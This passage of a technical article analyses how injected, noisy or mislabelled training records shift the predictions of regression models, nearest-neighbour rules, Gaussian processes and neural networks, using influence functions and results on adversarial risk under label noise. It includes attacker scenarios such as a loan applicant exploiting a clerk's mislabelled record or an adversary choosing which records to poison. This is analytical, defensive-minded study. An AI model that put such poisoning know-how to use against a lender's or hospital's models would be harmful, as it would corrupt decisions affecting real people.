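and the noise variance cancels. Ridge regression fits the same pattern, with $h_\lambda$ in place of $h$. As Nickl and colleagues show, its penalty corresponds to a prior belief that the weights are normally distributed around zero.

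The gain depends partly on $\tau^2$, the noise variance assumed for every record, but not on $\sigma^2$, the actual variance of a noisy point's offset. A bank that believes its records are accurate to within 2 points will set $\tau$ low and so give a noisy point more influence, whatever the value of $\sigma$. The weight $\varepsilon$ acts through the assumed variance, since giving a record half the usual weight is the same as assuming that its noise variance is twice as large.

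As the test input moves away from the data, a straight line's leverage keeps growing and its gain approaches 1. A Gaussian process's gain usually levels off below 1, because with a standard choice of correlations $s^2$ rises only to the prior variance. If the prior variance is $4\tau^2$, the gain cannot exceed 0.8.

All these formulas assume fixed model settings. In practice, people often choose $\lambda$, $\tau^2$ or the range of the correlations from the same data, so an extreme enough record can change these settings too. The shift is then no longer exactly proportional to the offset.

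### Other predictors

A $k$-nearest-neighbour rule predicts the average target value of the $k$ training records closest to the test input $z$. A point injected at $z$ is at distance zero, so it replaces the most distant of these records, and the injected target value gets a weight of $1/k$ in the average.

The change in the prediction also depends on the value of the record that the injected point replaces. Suppose the five nearest borrowers repaid 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80 per cent, and the one who repaid 80 is the furthest away. The clean prediction is 70. An invented borrower who repaid 100 has an offset of 30, which would raise the prediction by 30/5 = 6, but it rises by only 4, to 74, because the 80 is removed. An invented borrower who repaid exactly 70 would lower the prediction to 68. A noisy point therefore causes a small average shift here, which it never does in linear regression.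 The gain of $1/k$ is the amount that each further point of offset adds to the prediction.

The next table compares several rules on the same five inputs. The Gaussian process has a prior variance of $4\tau^2$ and a correlation of $e^{-d^2/2}$ between inputs a distance $d$ apart. The quartic has five weights, enough to pass through all five original records.

| Predictor | Gain at $z = 0$ | Gain at $z = 2$ | Gain at $z = 6$ |
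|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all target values | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Least-squares line | 0.167 | 0.375 | 0.792 |
| Ridge line, slope penalty 10 | 0.167 | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| Three nearest neighbours | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Gaussian process | 0.388 | 0.422 | 0.800 |
| Quartic | 0.5 | 0.5 | above 0.99999 |
| One nearest neighbour, averaging ties | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The gain depends on the predictor's assumptions as well as on the data. The average of all target values has the lowest gain at 6 because it assumes the input makes no difference, so all five records count fully everywhere. The Gaussian process has more than twice the line's gain at 0 because it relies mostly on nearby records. Three nearest neighbours has the same gain at 6 as at 0 because it averages three records however far away they are, so its gain does not show that the test input lies outside the data.

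Some rules, such as one nearest neighbour at $z = 6$, fit their data exactly, meaning that their output at every training input equals the recorded target. Once the adversary injects a record at $z$, the test input is a training input, so such a rule must output the target the adversary wrote. The prediction shifts by the full offset, so the gain is 1.

Honest records cannot prevent this. The line has only two weights, so it can't fit all six records exactly, and its movement towards the bad record is limited by the error this adds on honest ones. A flexible enough rule can fit the bad record and all the honest ones exactly, so the honest records don't limit it in this way. If a bank predicted from the single nearest neighbour, one invented borrower whose details exactly matched the applicant's would set the prediction, even if the bank had records of a million almost identical borrowers.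 For such rules, a high gain does not indicate that data are scarce.

The damage can also stay local, as it does with one nearest neighbour. A record injected at 6 changes predictions only for inputs above 4, where it is the closest record, so the original five inputs keep their predictions. This suits the applicant better than a linear model, where the same attack would shift almost everyone's prediction.

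Kernel interpolation is the Gaussian process with $\tau^2 = 0$. The formula becomes $s^2/s^2$, so the gain is 1 wherever the model has any uncertainty left. The gain can also be 1 in linear regression with more weights than records. Then $X^\top X$ has no inverse, and many sets of weights fit perfectly. *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums* (2022) extends the definition of leverage to this case with a generalised inverse. Under that definition, a record whose input is not a weighted sum of the others has a leverage of exactly 1, so such an injected point has a gain of 1. For example, if a line is fitted to a single record, adding a second record at any other input completely determines the line.

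Exact fitting fails only if the data contradict each other, as when an honest record already sits at $z$ with a different target value. The quartic then predicts the midpoint of the two values, so its gain is 0.5 at $z = 0$ and $z = 2$. There is no honest record at $z = 6$. Five weights cannot in general fit six records exactly, but the quartic's leverage there is about 160,000, so its gain is within 0.00001 of 1.

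## How far does it move a neural network's prediction?

There is no formula for a neural network's trained parameters, so nobody can solve exactly for how they would change if one record were added to the training data. Schmitt and colleagues approximate the change by treating the training loss as quadratic and the network's output as linear in the parameters, close to their trained values. An injected point with offset $\delta$ and weight $\varepsilon$ then shifts the prediction by about $\varepsilon\delta v$, where $v$ replaces leverage.

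### Gradient and curvature

The gradient of the prediction, $g$, has one entry per parameter, which is the rate at which the output at $z$ changes with that parameter. A linear model's output is $z^\top\theta$, so its gradient is $z$. A network's gradient also depends on the current parameter values.

The Hessian, $H$, describes the curvature of the average training loss. It is a matrix with a row and a column for each parameter, and its entries measure how quickly the slopes of the loss change as the parameters change. At a minimum the slopes are zero, but the loss rises steeply in some directions and barely in others. An injected record pushes the parameters away from the minimum, and the loss on the rest of the data pushes them back. The inverse, $H^{-1}$, converts the record's push into the distance the parameters move before the two pushes balance.

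With $N$ training examples,

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\,g^\top H^{-1} g .$$

Mathematicians can always divide the space of parameters into directions that the Hessian treats independently, its eigenvectors. If the loss has curvature $\lambda_i$ along direction $i$, and the output changes by $g_i$ per unit of movement along it, then

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \frac{g_i^2}{\lambda_i} .$$

Suppose a model trained on 100 records has two such directions. Along the first, the output changes by 1 per unit and the loss has curvature 1. Along the second, the output changes by 0.1 per unit and the curvature is 0.001. They contribute 1 and 10 to the sum, so $v = 0.11$. The second direction accounts for ten elevenths of this, despite its smaller effect on the output, because the training data hardly constrain it and one bad record can push the parameters a long way along it.

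A network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so in practice nobody computes the full matrix. Software can multiply the Hessian by a vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, and an iterative method uses these products to solve $Hx = g$. Then $v = g^\top x/N$, so solving once gives the approximate shift at that test input for every possible offset.

### From the extra record to the shift

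The calculation uses an influence function, which gives the rate at which trained parameters change as one example's weight increases. An injected point starts with a weight of zero because it isn't in the data yet. Statisticians developed influence functions in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small datasets. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied them to neural networks.

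Let $L(\theta)$ be the average training loss, with each squared error halved so that an injected point with $\varepsilon = 1$ has the same weight as an ordinary record. Let $\ell(\theta) = \tfrac12\bigl(u_\theta(z)-y\bigr)^2$ be the injected point's loss, and let $\theta'$ be the parameters after retraining.

1. At the new optimum the slopes of the two losses cancel:
$$\nabla L(\theta') + \frac{\varepsilon}{N}\nabla\ell(\theta') = 0 .$$

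2. The old loss has no slope at the old optimum $\theta$, so a short distance away its slope is about $H(\theta'-\theta)$. The slope of $\ell$ has hardly changed over that distance, so its value at $\theta$ will do. Solving for the change in the parameters gives what Schmitt and colleagues call Lemma 1:
$$\theta'-\theta = -\frac{\varepsilon}{N}H^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta) + O\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{N^2}\right) .$$
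The last term stands for an error that shrinks at least as fast as $\varepsilon^2/N^2$.

3. The slope of the injected point's loss is its error times the gradient of the prediction, $(u_\theta(z)-y)\,g = -\delta g$. The two minus signs cancel, and the parameters change by about $\frac{\varepsilon}{N}\delta H^{-1}g$.

4. Multiplying this change by $g$ gives the shift in the prediction, $\varepsilon\delta v$, in the direction of the bad target value.

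When Schmitt and colleagues apply Lemma 1 to the injected point they leave out its minus sign, which would send the parameters the wrong way. The slip has no effect on their results, which concern only the size of the shift and its square. Proposition 4 covers an adversarial point:

$$\bigl|u_{\theta'}(z)-u_\theta(z)\bigr| = \varepsilon\,|\delta|\,v + O\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon^2}{N^2}\right) .$$

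Proposition 5 covers a noisy point, and averages over the noise:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(u_{\theta'}(z)-u_\theta(z)\bigr)^2\Bigr] = \varepsilon^2\sigma^2v^2 + O\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon^3}{N^3}\right) .$$

For example, if $v = 0.01$, a false record at full weight with an offset of 30 points shifts the prediction by about 0.3 points. Noise with a standard deviation of 30 points shifts it by a root-mean-square 0.3 points.

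### At full weight

For the line fitted to five inputs in the previous section, $g = z$ and $H = X^\top X/N$. The two factors of $N$ cancel, so $v$ is exactly the leverage $h$. The table compares the first-order shift, $\varepsilon\delta v$, with the exact shift for an offset of 10.

| Test input $z$ | $v$ | First-order, $\varepsilon = 1$ | Exact, $\varepsilon = 1$ | First-order, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Exact, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
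|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.67 | 0.2 | 0.196 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 | 3.75 | 0.6 | 0.566 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 38 | 7.92 | 3.8 | 2.75 |

At $z = 6$ and full weight, the formula gives a shift of 38, nearly four times the offset. No line could move that far, because the pull falls to zero when the prediction reaches the bad target. The formula keeps the pull at its initial value, when the gap is 10, even as the gap closes. It therefore overestimates the shift by a factor of exactly $1+\varepsilon v$.

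This doesn't contradict the propositions, which hold in the limit as $\varepsilon/N$ goes to zero. Training on one more record raises its weight from 0 to 1, which is a finite step. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) also describes removing data as a finite step along a path of changing weights, which influence functions approximate with a straight line. When a record is removed, the error of this approximation is in the opposite direction. For example, the first-order estimate for deleting the false record at $z = 6$ was 1.65 instead of 7.92.

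For a fixed model, $v$ shrinks like $1/N$ as the training set grows, so the first-order formula becomes accurate even at full weight. The error would be very small for a bank's model with 20 weights trained on 10,000 records. This accuracy isn't guaranteed for a network with more parameters than training examples, because the loss may be nearly flat in many parameter directions.

A different approximation avoids the problem. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, calculate how predictions respond when the target value of an example changes and its weight stays the same. An injected point can enter the data in two stages that suit this method. First, add a record whose target equals the clean prediction. The model already fits it perfectly, so no parameter moves, but the record makes the loss more curved, and the Hessian becomes $H +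 \frac{\varepsilon}{N}gg^\top$. Then change the record's target by a small amount $\delta$. The Sherman–Morrison identity gives the response,

$$\delta\,\frac{\varepsilon v}{1+\varepsilon v} ,$$

which is the linear model's exact formula with $v$ in place of $h$. For a smooth network at a minimum where the loss curves upward in every direction, it is correct to first order in the offset at any weight. Schmitt and colleagues' version requires a small weight, and this one requires a small offset.

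### When the offset is large

Definition 8 allows an adversary an "arbitrarily large" offset $\delta$, but the formula's error term, written only in terms of $\varepsilon$ and $N$, has a hidden constant that grows with $\delta$. The formula is accurate for any fixed offset if the weight is small enough, but at a fixed weight, a large enough offset can make it useless.

Schmitt and colleagues let $u$ be any smooth quantity computed from the trained parameters, not just the network's direct output, which they call $f$. For example, $u$ could be the power a wind turbine will produce according to a weather model that runs six hours at a time. In that case $g$ is the gradient of $u$, while $H$ still comes from the training of $f$. The simplest example is their model of a patient's chance of surviving one year, $f = \theta$, from which a doctor computes the chance of surviving ten, $u = \theta^{10}$.

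Suppose that 90 of 100 patients in the data survived the year. The trained parameter is 0.9 and the ten-year prediction is 34.9 per cent. The slope of $\theta^{10}$ at 0.9 is 3.87 and the Hessian is 1, so $v = 3.87^2/100$, or 0.15. Now add one ten-year record at full weight. Retraining minimises

$$\tfrac12(\theta-0.9)^2 + \tfrac{1}{200}\bigl(\theta^{10}-y\bigr)^2 ,$$

which a computer can do exactly. The table gives the shifts in percentage points.

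| Injected ten-year record | Offset | $\delta v$ | $\delta v/(1+v)$ | Exact shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 20 points too high | +20 | +3.0 | +2.6 | +2.9 |
| Target 20 points too low | −20 | −3.0 | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Patient survived | +65.1 | +9.8 | +8.5 | +11.9 |
| Patient died | −34.9 | −5.2 | −4.6 | −3.9 |

Both approximations are symmetric, but the exact shifts are larger upward than downward because the curve $\theta^{10}$ gets steeper as $\theta$ rises, so each step up makes the next one easier. For an unrealistic target of 500 per cent, the first-order formula gives a shift of 70 points, but the prediction rises by about 396, which is 85 per cent of the offset.

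In other models the formula overestimates the shift. If the output is a probability that can't exceed 1, the true shift levels off while the formula's estimate keeps growing in proportion to the offset. Proposition 4 is therefore not a practical guide when an adversary can write any number into the file, although it still gives the rate at which the prediction begins to shift as the offset increases from zero.

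The asymmetry matters for noisy points too. Carrying the expansion one step further gives

$$u_{\theta'}(z)-u_\theta(z) = \varepsilon v\,\delta - \varepsilon^2v^2\,\delta + \varepsilon^2c\,\delta^2 + \dots ,$$

where $c$ depends on how curved the model is and is zero in linear regression. Averaging over zero-mean noise removes the terms in $\delta$ but leaves $\varepsilon^2c\sigma^2$. In a curved model, zero-mean noise therefore shifts the average prediction.

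The survival model shows this even with simple noise. If the injected patient's outcome is drawn at random, with survival at the model's own probability of 34.9 per cent, the offsets average zero. The predicted chance of survival then rises by 11.9 points with probability 0.349 and falls by 3.9 points with probability 0.651. That is an average rise of 1.6 points from a record that contains no information about patients. Proposition 5 gives a root-mean-square shift of 7.2 points, close to the exact 7.7, but a mean square doesn't show the direction of the average shift.

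One step in the proof of Proposition 5 also needs a stronger assumption about the noise than the finite variance required by Definition 9. Squaring the expansion produces terms in $\delta^3$ and $\delta^4$, and the proof averages these into its error term. With heavy-tailed noise, the average of $\delta^4$ can be infinite. For example, Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom has a finite variance, but the average of its fourth power is infinite.

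### What the proof assumes about the trained network

The second step of the derivation sets the slope of the old loss to zero, which is valid only if training has reached a local optimum. People often stop training a network before then. If training resumed, the parameters would keep moving even without a bad record, so comparing the predictions before and after would mix the effect of the record with the effect of the extra training.

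The formula does not require the optimum to be the best one overall or the model to describe the data correctly, so it assumes less than most Bayesian methods for measuring uncertainty. But it follows the optimum nearest to the trained parameters, and a bank that retrains from a new random start may end up at a different one.

The proof also requires an invertible Hessian. If the loss is completely flat in some direction that affects the prediction, $v$ is infinite. The corrected gain, $v/(1+v)$, approaches 1 as the direction flattens, which agrees with the earlier result for rules that fit their data exactly. Negative curvature is a worse problem. A network that has stopped short of a minimum may have directions in which the loss curves downward, and these contribute negative terms to $v$. If these outweigh the positive terms, the formula gives a shift away from the bad record.

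Researchers usually repair the Hessian by damping it (adding a small constant to every curvature) or by replacing it with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which omits the network's own curvature and has no negative curvatures. Damping has the same algebra as a ridge penalty, but a ridge penalty changes the trained model, whereas damping changes only the estimate and leaves the network's prediction as easy to move as before. In the example with two directions, damping of 0.01 cuts $v$ from 0.11 to 0.019 because it raises the curvature used for the nearly flat direction to eleven times its true value.

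Some calculations add damping without anyone choosing it. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) show in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* that stopping a common iterative solver after $J$ steps of size $\alpha$ is roughly equivalent to adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to every curvature. With 1,000 steps of size 0.01, the added amount is 0.1. They also found that leaving out the flatter directions made influence estimates noticeably worse.

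Schmitt and colleagues assume bounded second derivatives. An error as small as $\varepsilon^2/N^2$ requires the slightly stronger assumption that the Hessian doesn't change abruptly near the optimum. Many networks use ReLU, a function that is zero for negative inputs and a straight line for positive ones, so its slope jumps at zero. Koh and Liang tested a similar kink in the hinge loss, which a linear classifier called a support vector machine minimises. Influence functions considerably overestimated the effect of removing individual images. After Koh and Liang replaced the kink with a smooth curve in the influence calculation only, the estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the real changes.

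### Tests that remove examples

Schmitt and colleagues prove their propositions but don't test them by adding bad records to a network's training data. Their experiments measure uncertainty in weather forecasts and replace the inverse Hessian with a matrix that is easier to compute. Most evidence on the approximation comes from tests of influence functions in general, and these tests typically remove training examples instead of adding them.

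In early checks on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images and chose a test image that it misclassified. They then retrained the model without each of the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on that test image, one at a time. The estimated changes in loss closely matched the real ones.

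They then deliberately violated the method's assumptions by testing it on a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the images. The network had not converged after 500,000 steps, since another 500,000 reduced its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Its Hessian also had negative curvature, so they added damping of 0.01. They removed each of the 100 most influential images in turn and continued training from the existing parameters. The correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86. That is encouraging for a tiny network, but correlation ignores scale, so estimates that were all ten times too small could still have a correlation of 1.

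Wang and colleagues ran a harder test on larger models, including the image classifier ResNet-9 and the language model GPT-2. They drew 100 random halves of the training data and retrained on each half with several random seeds, which set a run's starting parameters and the order of its examples. For GPT-2 alone, this took 1,000 fine-tuned models. They then compared the real outcomes for 100 test examples with those that influence functions predicted. With their improved solver for the inverse Hessian, the rank correlation between the two was around 0.5 in many settings, and often rose to 0.6 when they averaged estimates from several trained networks. For ResNet-9 it reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for an older approximation.

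Much of the earlier inaccuracy therefore came from numerical errors in the Hessian calculations. The remaining inaccuracy is harder to interpret for a single injected record, because removing half the data is a far larger change than adding one record, and a rank correlation measures only whether the estimates rank the outcomes correctly.

Evidence from language models trained from scratch is even more indirect. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (roughly, word fragments), with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They then checked whether influence functions gave those sentences the highest scores. Among the ten highest-scoring sentences for each test case, up to 86 per cent had the right pattern for one grammatical phenomenon, but no more than 35 per cent contained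 the right fact. Many of the others were more loosely related, such as sentences about only one of the two places in a geographical fact. The method rescaled every gradient to the same length, so its scores don't measure how far a prediction would move.

### Tests that change target values

Geertsema and Geertsema studied a case much closer to this one. They trained small networks with one hidden layer until the loss had almost no slope, made random changes to training targets, and retrained from the existing parameters after each change. They scored their estimated shifts against the actual ones with $R^2$, which does take scale into account. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 is no better than always guessing the average shift, and a negative score is worse than that.

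| Data | Training examples | Response to targets | Ordinary influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman #1, a standard regression test | 2,000 | 0.998 | −0.42 |
| MAGIC, gamma-ray telescope data | 14,265 | 1.000 | −0.20 |
| HIGGS, particle physics data | 1,000,000 | 0.991 | −0.21 |
| MNIST | 2,000 | 0.924 | −0.20 |

The ordinary influence function fails because it measures how the prediction responds to a training example's weight, rather than to its target. For squared loss, Geertsema and Geertsema prove that this influence equals the response to the target multiplied by the example's residual, the difference between its target and the model's output. A well-fitted honest record has a residual near zero, so its influence is near zero even if changing its target would move the prediction a long way. An attacker who ranked existing records by influence could therefore overlook the best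 ones to relabel. Schmitt and colleagues' formula avoids this failure because an injected point's residual is the offset itself.

The high scores depend on favourable conditions. The networks were small and smooth, training had converged, and the calculation used the exact Hessian. When the Gauss–Newton matrix replaced the Hessian, the scores fell to 0.93–0.96 on the first three datasets and to 0.74 on MNIST. The changes to class labels were also mild. On MNIST they moved 1 to 30 per cent of an image's label to another digit, whereas an attacker would move all of it.

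Geertsema and Geertsema tested changes of different sizes on a well-known set of Californian house prices, in which every value above \$500,000 is recorded as \$500,001, an error that always goes in the same direction. They raised those recorded values and retrained the network. Across 5,160 predictions for districts outside the training data, $R^2$ was 1.000 for an increase of 5 per cent and 0.977 for one of 50 per cent. Moderate offsets did little harm to the approximation in this network, but both increases are far smaller than the 5,080 per cent repayment that the loan applicant needed in the linear example.

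### Differences between training runs

Retraining from the existing parameters keeps a network near its old optimum. A bank that retrains from scratch would get a somewhat different model each time, even from identical data. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared how much this randomness and random reweighting of the training examples each contributed to uncertainty about the predicted class. On average, reweighting contributed 11 per cent as much as random seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 66 per cent as much on a set of only 900 skin-lesion images.

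Jain and Bates also used influence functions to estimate how reweighting the training data would affect a small network trained on MNIST. The uncertainty estimates were about ten times smaller than those from Monte Carlo Dropout, which measures how much a network's output varies when random parts of it are switched off. They suspect that a calculation based on one trained network misses the randomness of training. The comparison does not show that the influence functions gave wrong estimates of the effect of reweighting, because Dropout also gives only an estimate and nobody retrained the network to check. The influence calculation also covered only the last two layers, which may have made its estimates smaller.

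This randomness makes a small shift from an injected point hard to detect and hard to exploit. Suppose a bank's prediction for one applicant varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a false record raises it by 0.1 points on average. Measuring that rise with a standard error of 0.05 points would require training 3,200 networks with the record and 3,200 without it, assuming independent runs. The applicant gets only one run, and its random seed will usually change the prediction far more than the false record does.

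## What changes when there are many corrupted points?

One false record in a large dataset barely changes a linear model's prediction, but an attacker can add more, and a faulty data source usually produces more than one. When several points are injected at the test input, identical offsets add up, while independent zero-mean offsets increasingly cancel out as the number of points grows.

### Many points at the test input

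Suppose someone injects $k$ points at $z$, with offsets $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_k$. The steps that gave the shift for one point now give

$$\frac{h}{1+kh}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\delta_i = \bar\delta\,\frac{kh}{1+kh} ,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average offset. The $k$ records act like a single record with $k$ times the usual weight and the average offset.

If an adversary gives every record the same offset $\delta$, the shift is $\delta kh/(1+kh)$. If the offsets are independent draws with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, their average has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$, so the root-mean-square shift is $\sigma\sqrt{k}\,h/(1+kh)$. The table gives the multiples of $\delta$ and $\sigma$ for the line fitted to five inputs.

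| Injected points $k$ | Adversary, $z = 0$ | Noise, $z = 0$ | Adversary, $z = 6$ | Noise, $z = 6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

With enough records, the adversary can bring the prediction as close as they like to the target value they wrote. Noise at $z = 0$ does the most harm with five records, and does less as more are added.

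The peak comes from two opposing effects. Each extra record gives the injected group more weight against the honest data, but also brings the group's average offset closer to zero. The honest data at $z$ carry as much weight as $1/h$ records, which is five here. While the group is smaller than that, its weight grows almost in proportion to $k$, faster than the average offset shrinks. Once the group is larger, its weight is above one half and can't double, while the average offset keeps shrinking. At $k = 1/h$ the typical shift is $\sigma\sqrt{h}/2$. If the honest records are equally noisy, that is half the standard deviation of the clean prediction. At $z = 6$ the honest data carry only as much weight as a quarter of a record, so a single noisy point does more harm than several.

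An attacker can also make up for a limit on the values they can write by adding more records. In the earlier example of a bank with 10,000 records and a leverage of 0.002, one invented borrower who repaid 100 per cent could raise a prediction of 70 by only 0.06 points, but 250 such borrowers would raise it to 80. If those 250 records instead had independent noise of 30 points, they would typically shift the prediction by 0.63 points, and the typical shift would never exceed 0.67 points, however many records were added.

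Noise that has averaged out still affects the model. The noisy points scatter around the clean prediction, so a large group of them keeps the prediction near that value, whether or not it is correct. After 500 noisy points at $z = 0$, the leverage there has fallen from 0.2 to 0.002. If the bank then collects 500 genuine records at that input, they will on average remove only half of the clean prediction's error, compared with 99 per cent if the noisy points had not been added.

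### Errors that do not cancel

Averaging reduces only the part of the error that differs from record to record. For the thermometer that read 3 degrees too high on average, the constant error accounted for 90 per cent of the expected squared shift from one reading, and it accounts for 99.4 per cent with 20 readings.

A rival who tosses a coin for the sign of each offset gets noise that cancels. If they toss once and use the result for the whole batch, each record taken alone still meets Schmitt and colleagues' definition of a noisy point, but the shift is as large as an adversary's. Even weakly correlated offsets can do much of this damage. If every pair of offsets has a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because one clerk entered them all, 500 records at $z = 0$ typically shift the prediction by $0.32\sigma$ instead of $0.04\sigma$, and adding more records hardly reduces the shift. Cauchy noise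 does not average out even when the draws are independent, because the average of any number of draws has the same distribution as a single draw.

Much of this carries over to neural networks. For any model trained on squared loss,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}(u-y_i)^2 = k(u-\bar y)^2 + \text{a term that does not depend on } u ,$$

so the only things about the $k$ target values that affect the optimum are their number and their average, $\bar y$. In the model of ten-year survival, one patient with a randomly drawn outcome raised the prediction by 1.6 points on average. That bias fades as more such patients arrive, because their average outcome settles at the predicted 34.9 per cent.

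First-order influence estimates miss the levelling-off because they add up the effects of single records. For 500 identical points at $z = 0$, this gives a shift of 100 times the offset. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* notes that this additivity comes from the approximation and that real retraining is not additive. A sum can also hide how much the members of a group differ, because opposing effects cancel, as Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Groups Don't Move as One*. They found that the estimate tended to be less accurate for groups with more varied influences.

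### Wrong labels scattered through the data

Most label errors are spread across a dataset rather than concentrated at one input. If a learner picks the rule with the fewest disagreements, random flips mainly increase the amount of data it needs. Angluin and Laird showed that the correct rule still has the fewest disagreements on average. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a sufficient sample size that grows as $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, where $\eta$ is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 40 per cent, that is 25 times as much data as without noise.

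In a variant that Diochnos calls malicious classification noise, chance still decides which examples can be corrupted, but an adversary decides whether to flip each of those labels. Sloan proved that the sample size that is enough for random flips is also enough against this adversary. Whenever the adversary leaves a label alone, the right rule disagrees with one fewer label than it would have under random flips, and no wrong rule's disagreements can fall by more than one.

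The adversary becomes dangerous when they can also choose which examples to corrupt. In Diochnos's example, they can then force an error rate nearly twice the fraction of labels they flip, much as under nasty noise.

Sloan's theorem and the theorem for random flips both assume so much data that no available rule could fit all the wrong labels. Large neural networks can often fit them all without fitting the correct labels nearby any less well.

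### Moving the test input to a wrong label

Suppose a bank decides each loan application by copying the label, "repaid" or "defaulted", of the most similar past borrower. Clerks have flipped 1 per cent of the labels at random, and every past borrower similar to the applicant in fact defaulted. The bank then lends to the applicant by mistake with probability 1 per cent, however many past borrowers it has on record.

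If the applicant can adjust the figures on the form slightly, within a range that covers 100 past borrowers, the probability that at least one of those borrowers has a false "repaid" is 63 per cent. If the file grows tenfold, the same range covers 1,000 borrowers and the probability exceeds 99.99 per cent. The applicant doesn't need to change the training data, only to find a clerk's mistake and adjust their figures to match that borrower's.

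Using the majority label among the 11 most similar borrowers would be much safer. The prediction at any given input would be wrong only if at least six of the 11 labels were wrong, which has a probability of about 4 in ten billion.

Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, prove a general result of this kind. They consider a classifier $f$ that interpolates, or exactly fits, its training data, wrong labels included. If $f^*$ gives the true labels, the adversarial risk is

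$$R_\rho = P_z\bigl[\,\text{some } z' \text{ within distance } \rho \text{ of } z \text{ has } f(z') \neq f^*(z)\,\bigr] ,$$

the share of test inputs for which a change of at most $\rho$ can produce a wrong answer.

The theorem assumes that the $m$ training inputs are independent draws from the same distribution as the test inputs, and that each label flips independently with probability $\eta$. It applies to any kind of model and any training method, provided the model interpolates. Choose a closed and bounded region $C$ that contains a share $\mu(C)$ of the inputs, and let $N$ be the number of balls of radius $\rho/2$ needed to cover it. If

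$$m \ge \frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\,\log\frac{2N}{q} ,$$

then with probability at least $1-q$, every interpolating classifier has an adversarial risk of at least $\mu(C)/4$.

The proof has four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs in $C$ that belong to its more common true class. They make up at least half of $C$.
2. Discard the balls that contain very few of these inputs. The remaining balls still cover at least half of them.
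3. With $m$ examples, every remaining ball very probably contains at least one with a flipped label.
4. Any two points in a ball are at most $\rho$ apart. Every test input of that class in the ball is therefore within reach of a wrong label, which the classifier reproduces.

Suppose each input is a number between 0 and 1, with $\rho = 0.1$, a flip rate of 10 per cent and $q = 0.05$. Ten balls cover the interval, so about 4,800 examples guarantee that an attacker can cause an error on at least a quarter of test inputs. If each input instead consists of ten such numbers, and the attacker may change each by 0.1, covering the space takes ten billion balls, and the theorem requires about 21 trillion examples for the same guarantee.

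Paleka and Sanyal show that no general theorem could avoid this growth. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, they construct a classifier that fits $1.01^d$ noisy examples exactly but has adversarial risk close to zero when $d$ is large. The examples are so far apart that hardly any test input is near one. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) describes another favourable result, a proof by Chen and colleagues that linear classifiers trained against perturbed inputs can come close to the lowest possible risk if the perturbations are moderate.

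On MNIST, label noise raises the adversarial risk of real networks with only 50,000 training images, whereas the theorem would need at least 10^500. Paleka and Sanyal suspect that networks tend to fit a wrong label by changing their output over a wide area, especially in directions where the data hardly vary. To test this, they trained networks on 50 points with a tenth of the labels flipped. Each point had three coordinates, one of which was almost constant across the data. Moving along that coordinate by 0.04 was enough to change the predicted class for nearly all inputs. The test had only three runs, and their claim about networks remains a conjecture.

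### Random flips against chosen ones

An adversary who could choose where to put the wrong labels would spread them so that as many test inputs as possible were near one. Paleka and Sanyal compare such a poisoner, who places $\eta m$ wrong labels in a training set of size $m$, with random flips at the same rate in a set of size $T$. If the poisoner can achieve a substantial risk, and $T$ is larger than $m$ by roughly a factor of $\log m$, then with high probability

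$$R^{\text{random}}_{2\rho} \ge \tfrac12 R^{\text{poisoner}}_{\rho} .$$

The formal version counts only the risk from being near a wrong label, and leaves out test inputs that are vulnerable because they lie close to the true boundary between classes.

Random flips are therefore nearly as harmful as a poisoner's wrong labels at the same rate, but not at the same number. Suppose a poisoner with 10,000 examples and a rate of 1 per cent places 100 wrong labels so that half of all test inputs are within $\rho$ of one. By the theorem, about 304,000 examples are enough for random flips at the same rate to put a quarter of test inputs within $2\rho$ of a wrong label, with 95 per cent probability. About 3,040 of those examples will have wrong labels.

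The poisoner in this comparison also wants errors on as many inputs as possible. If the target is instead one applicant whose form is final, a poisoner needs only one record in the right place, while random flips offer no comparable guarantee. Random flips are as effective as poisoning here because the attacker can choose the test input after the errors have occurred. When the test input is fixed, the attacker can only choose where to place the bad records during training, and random noise removes that choice.

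### Numerical targets

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, find the same contrast when zero-mean noise corrupts numerical targets. A model that fits the training data exactly can still have an error that falls at the best possible rate as data accumulate, provided nobody moves the test input. If an attacker can move that input by up to a distance $r$, the error of any model that fits exactly includes an extra term, which depends on the largest target error among the training records within $r$ of the input.

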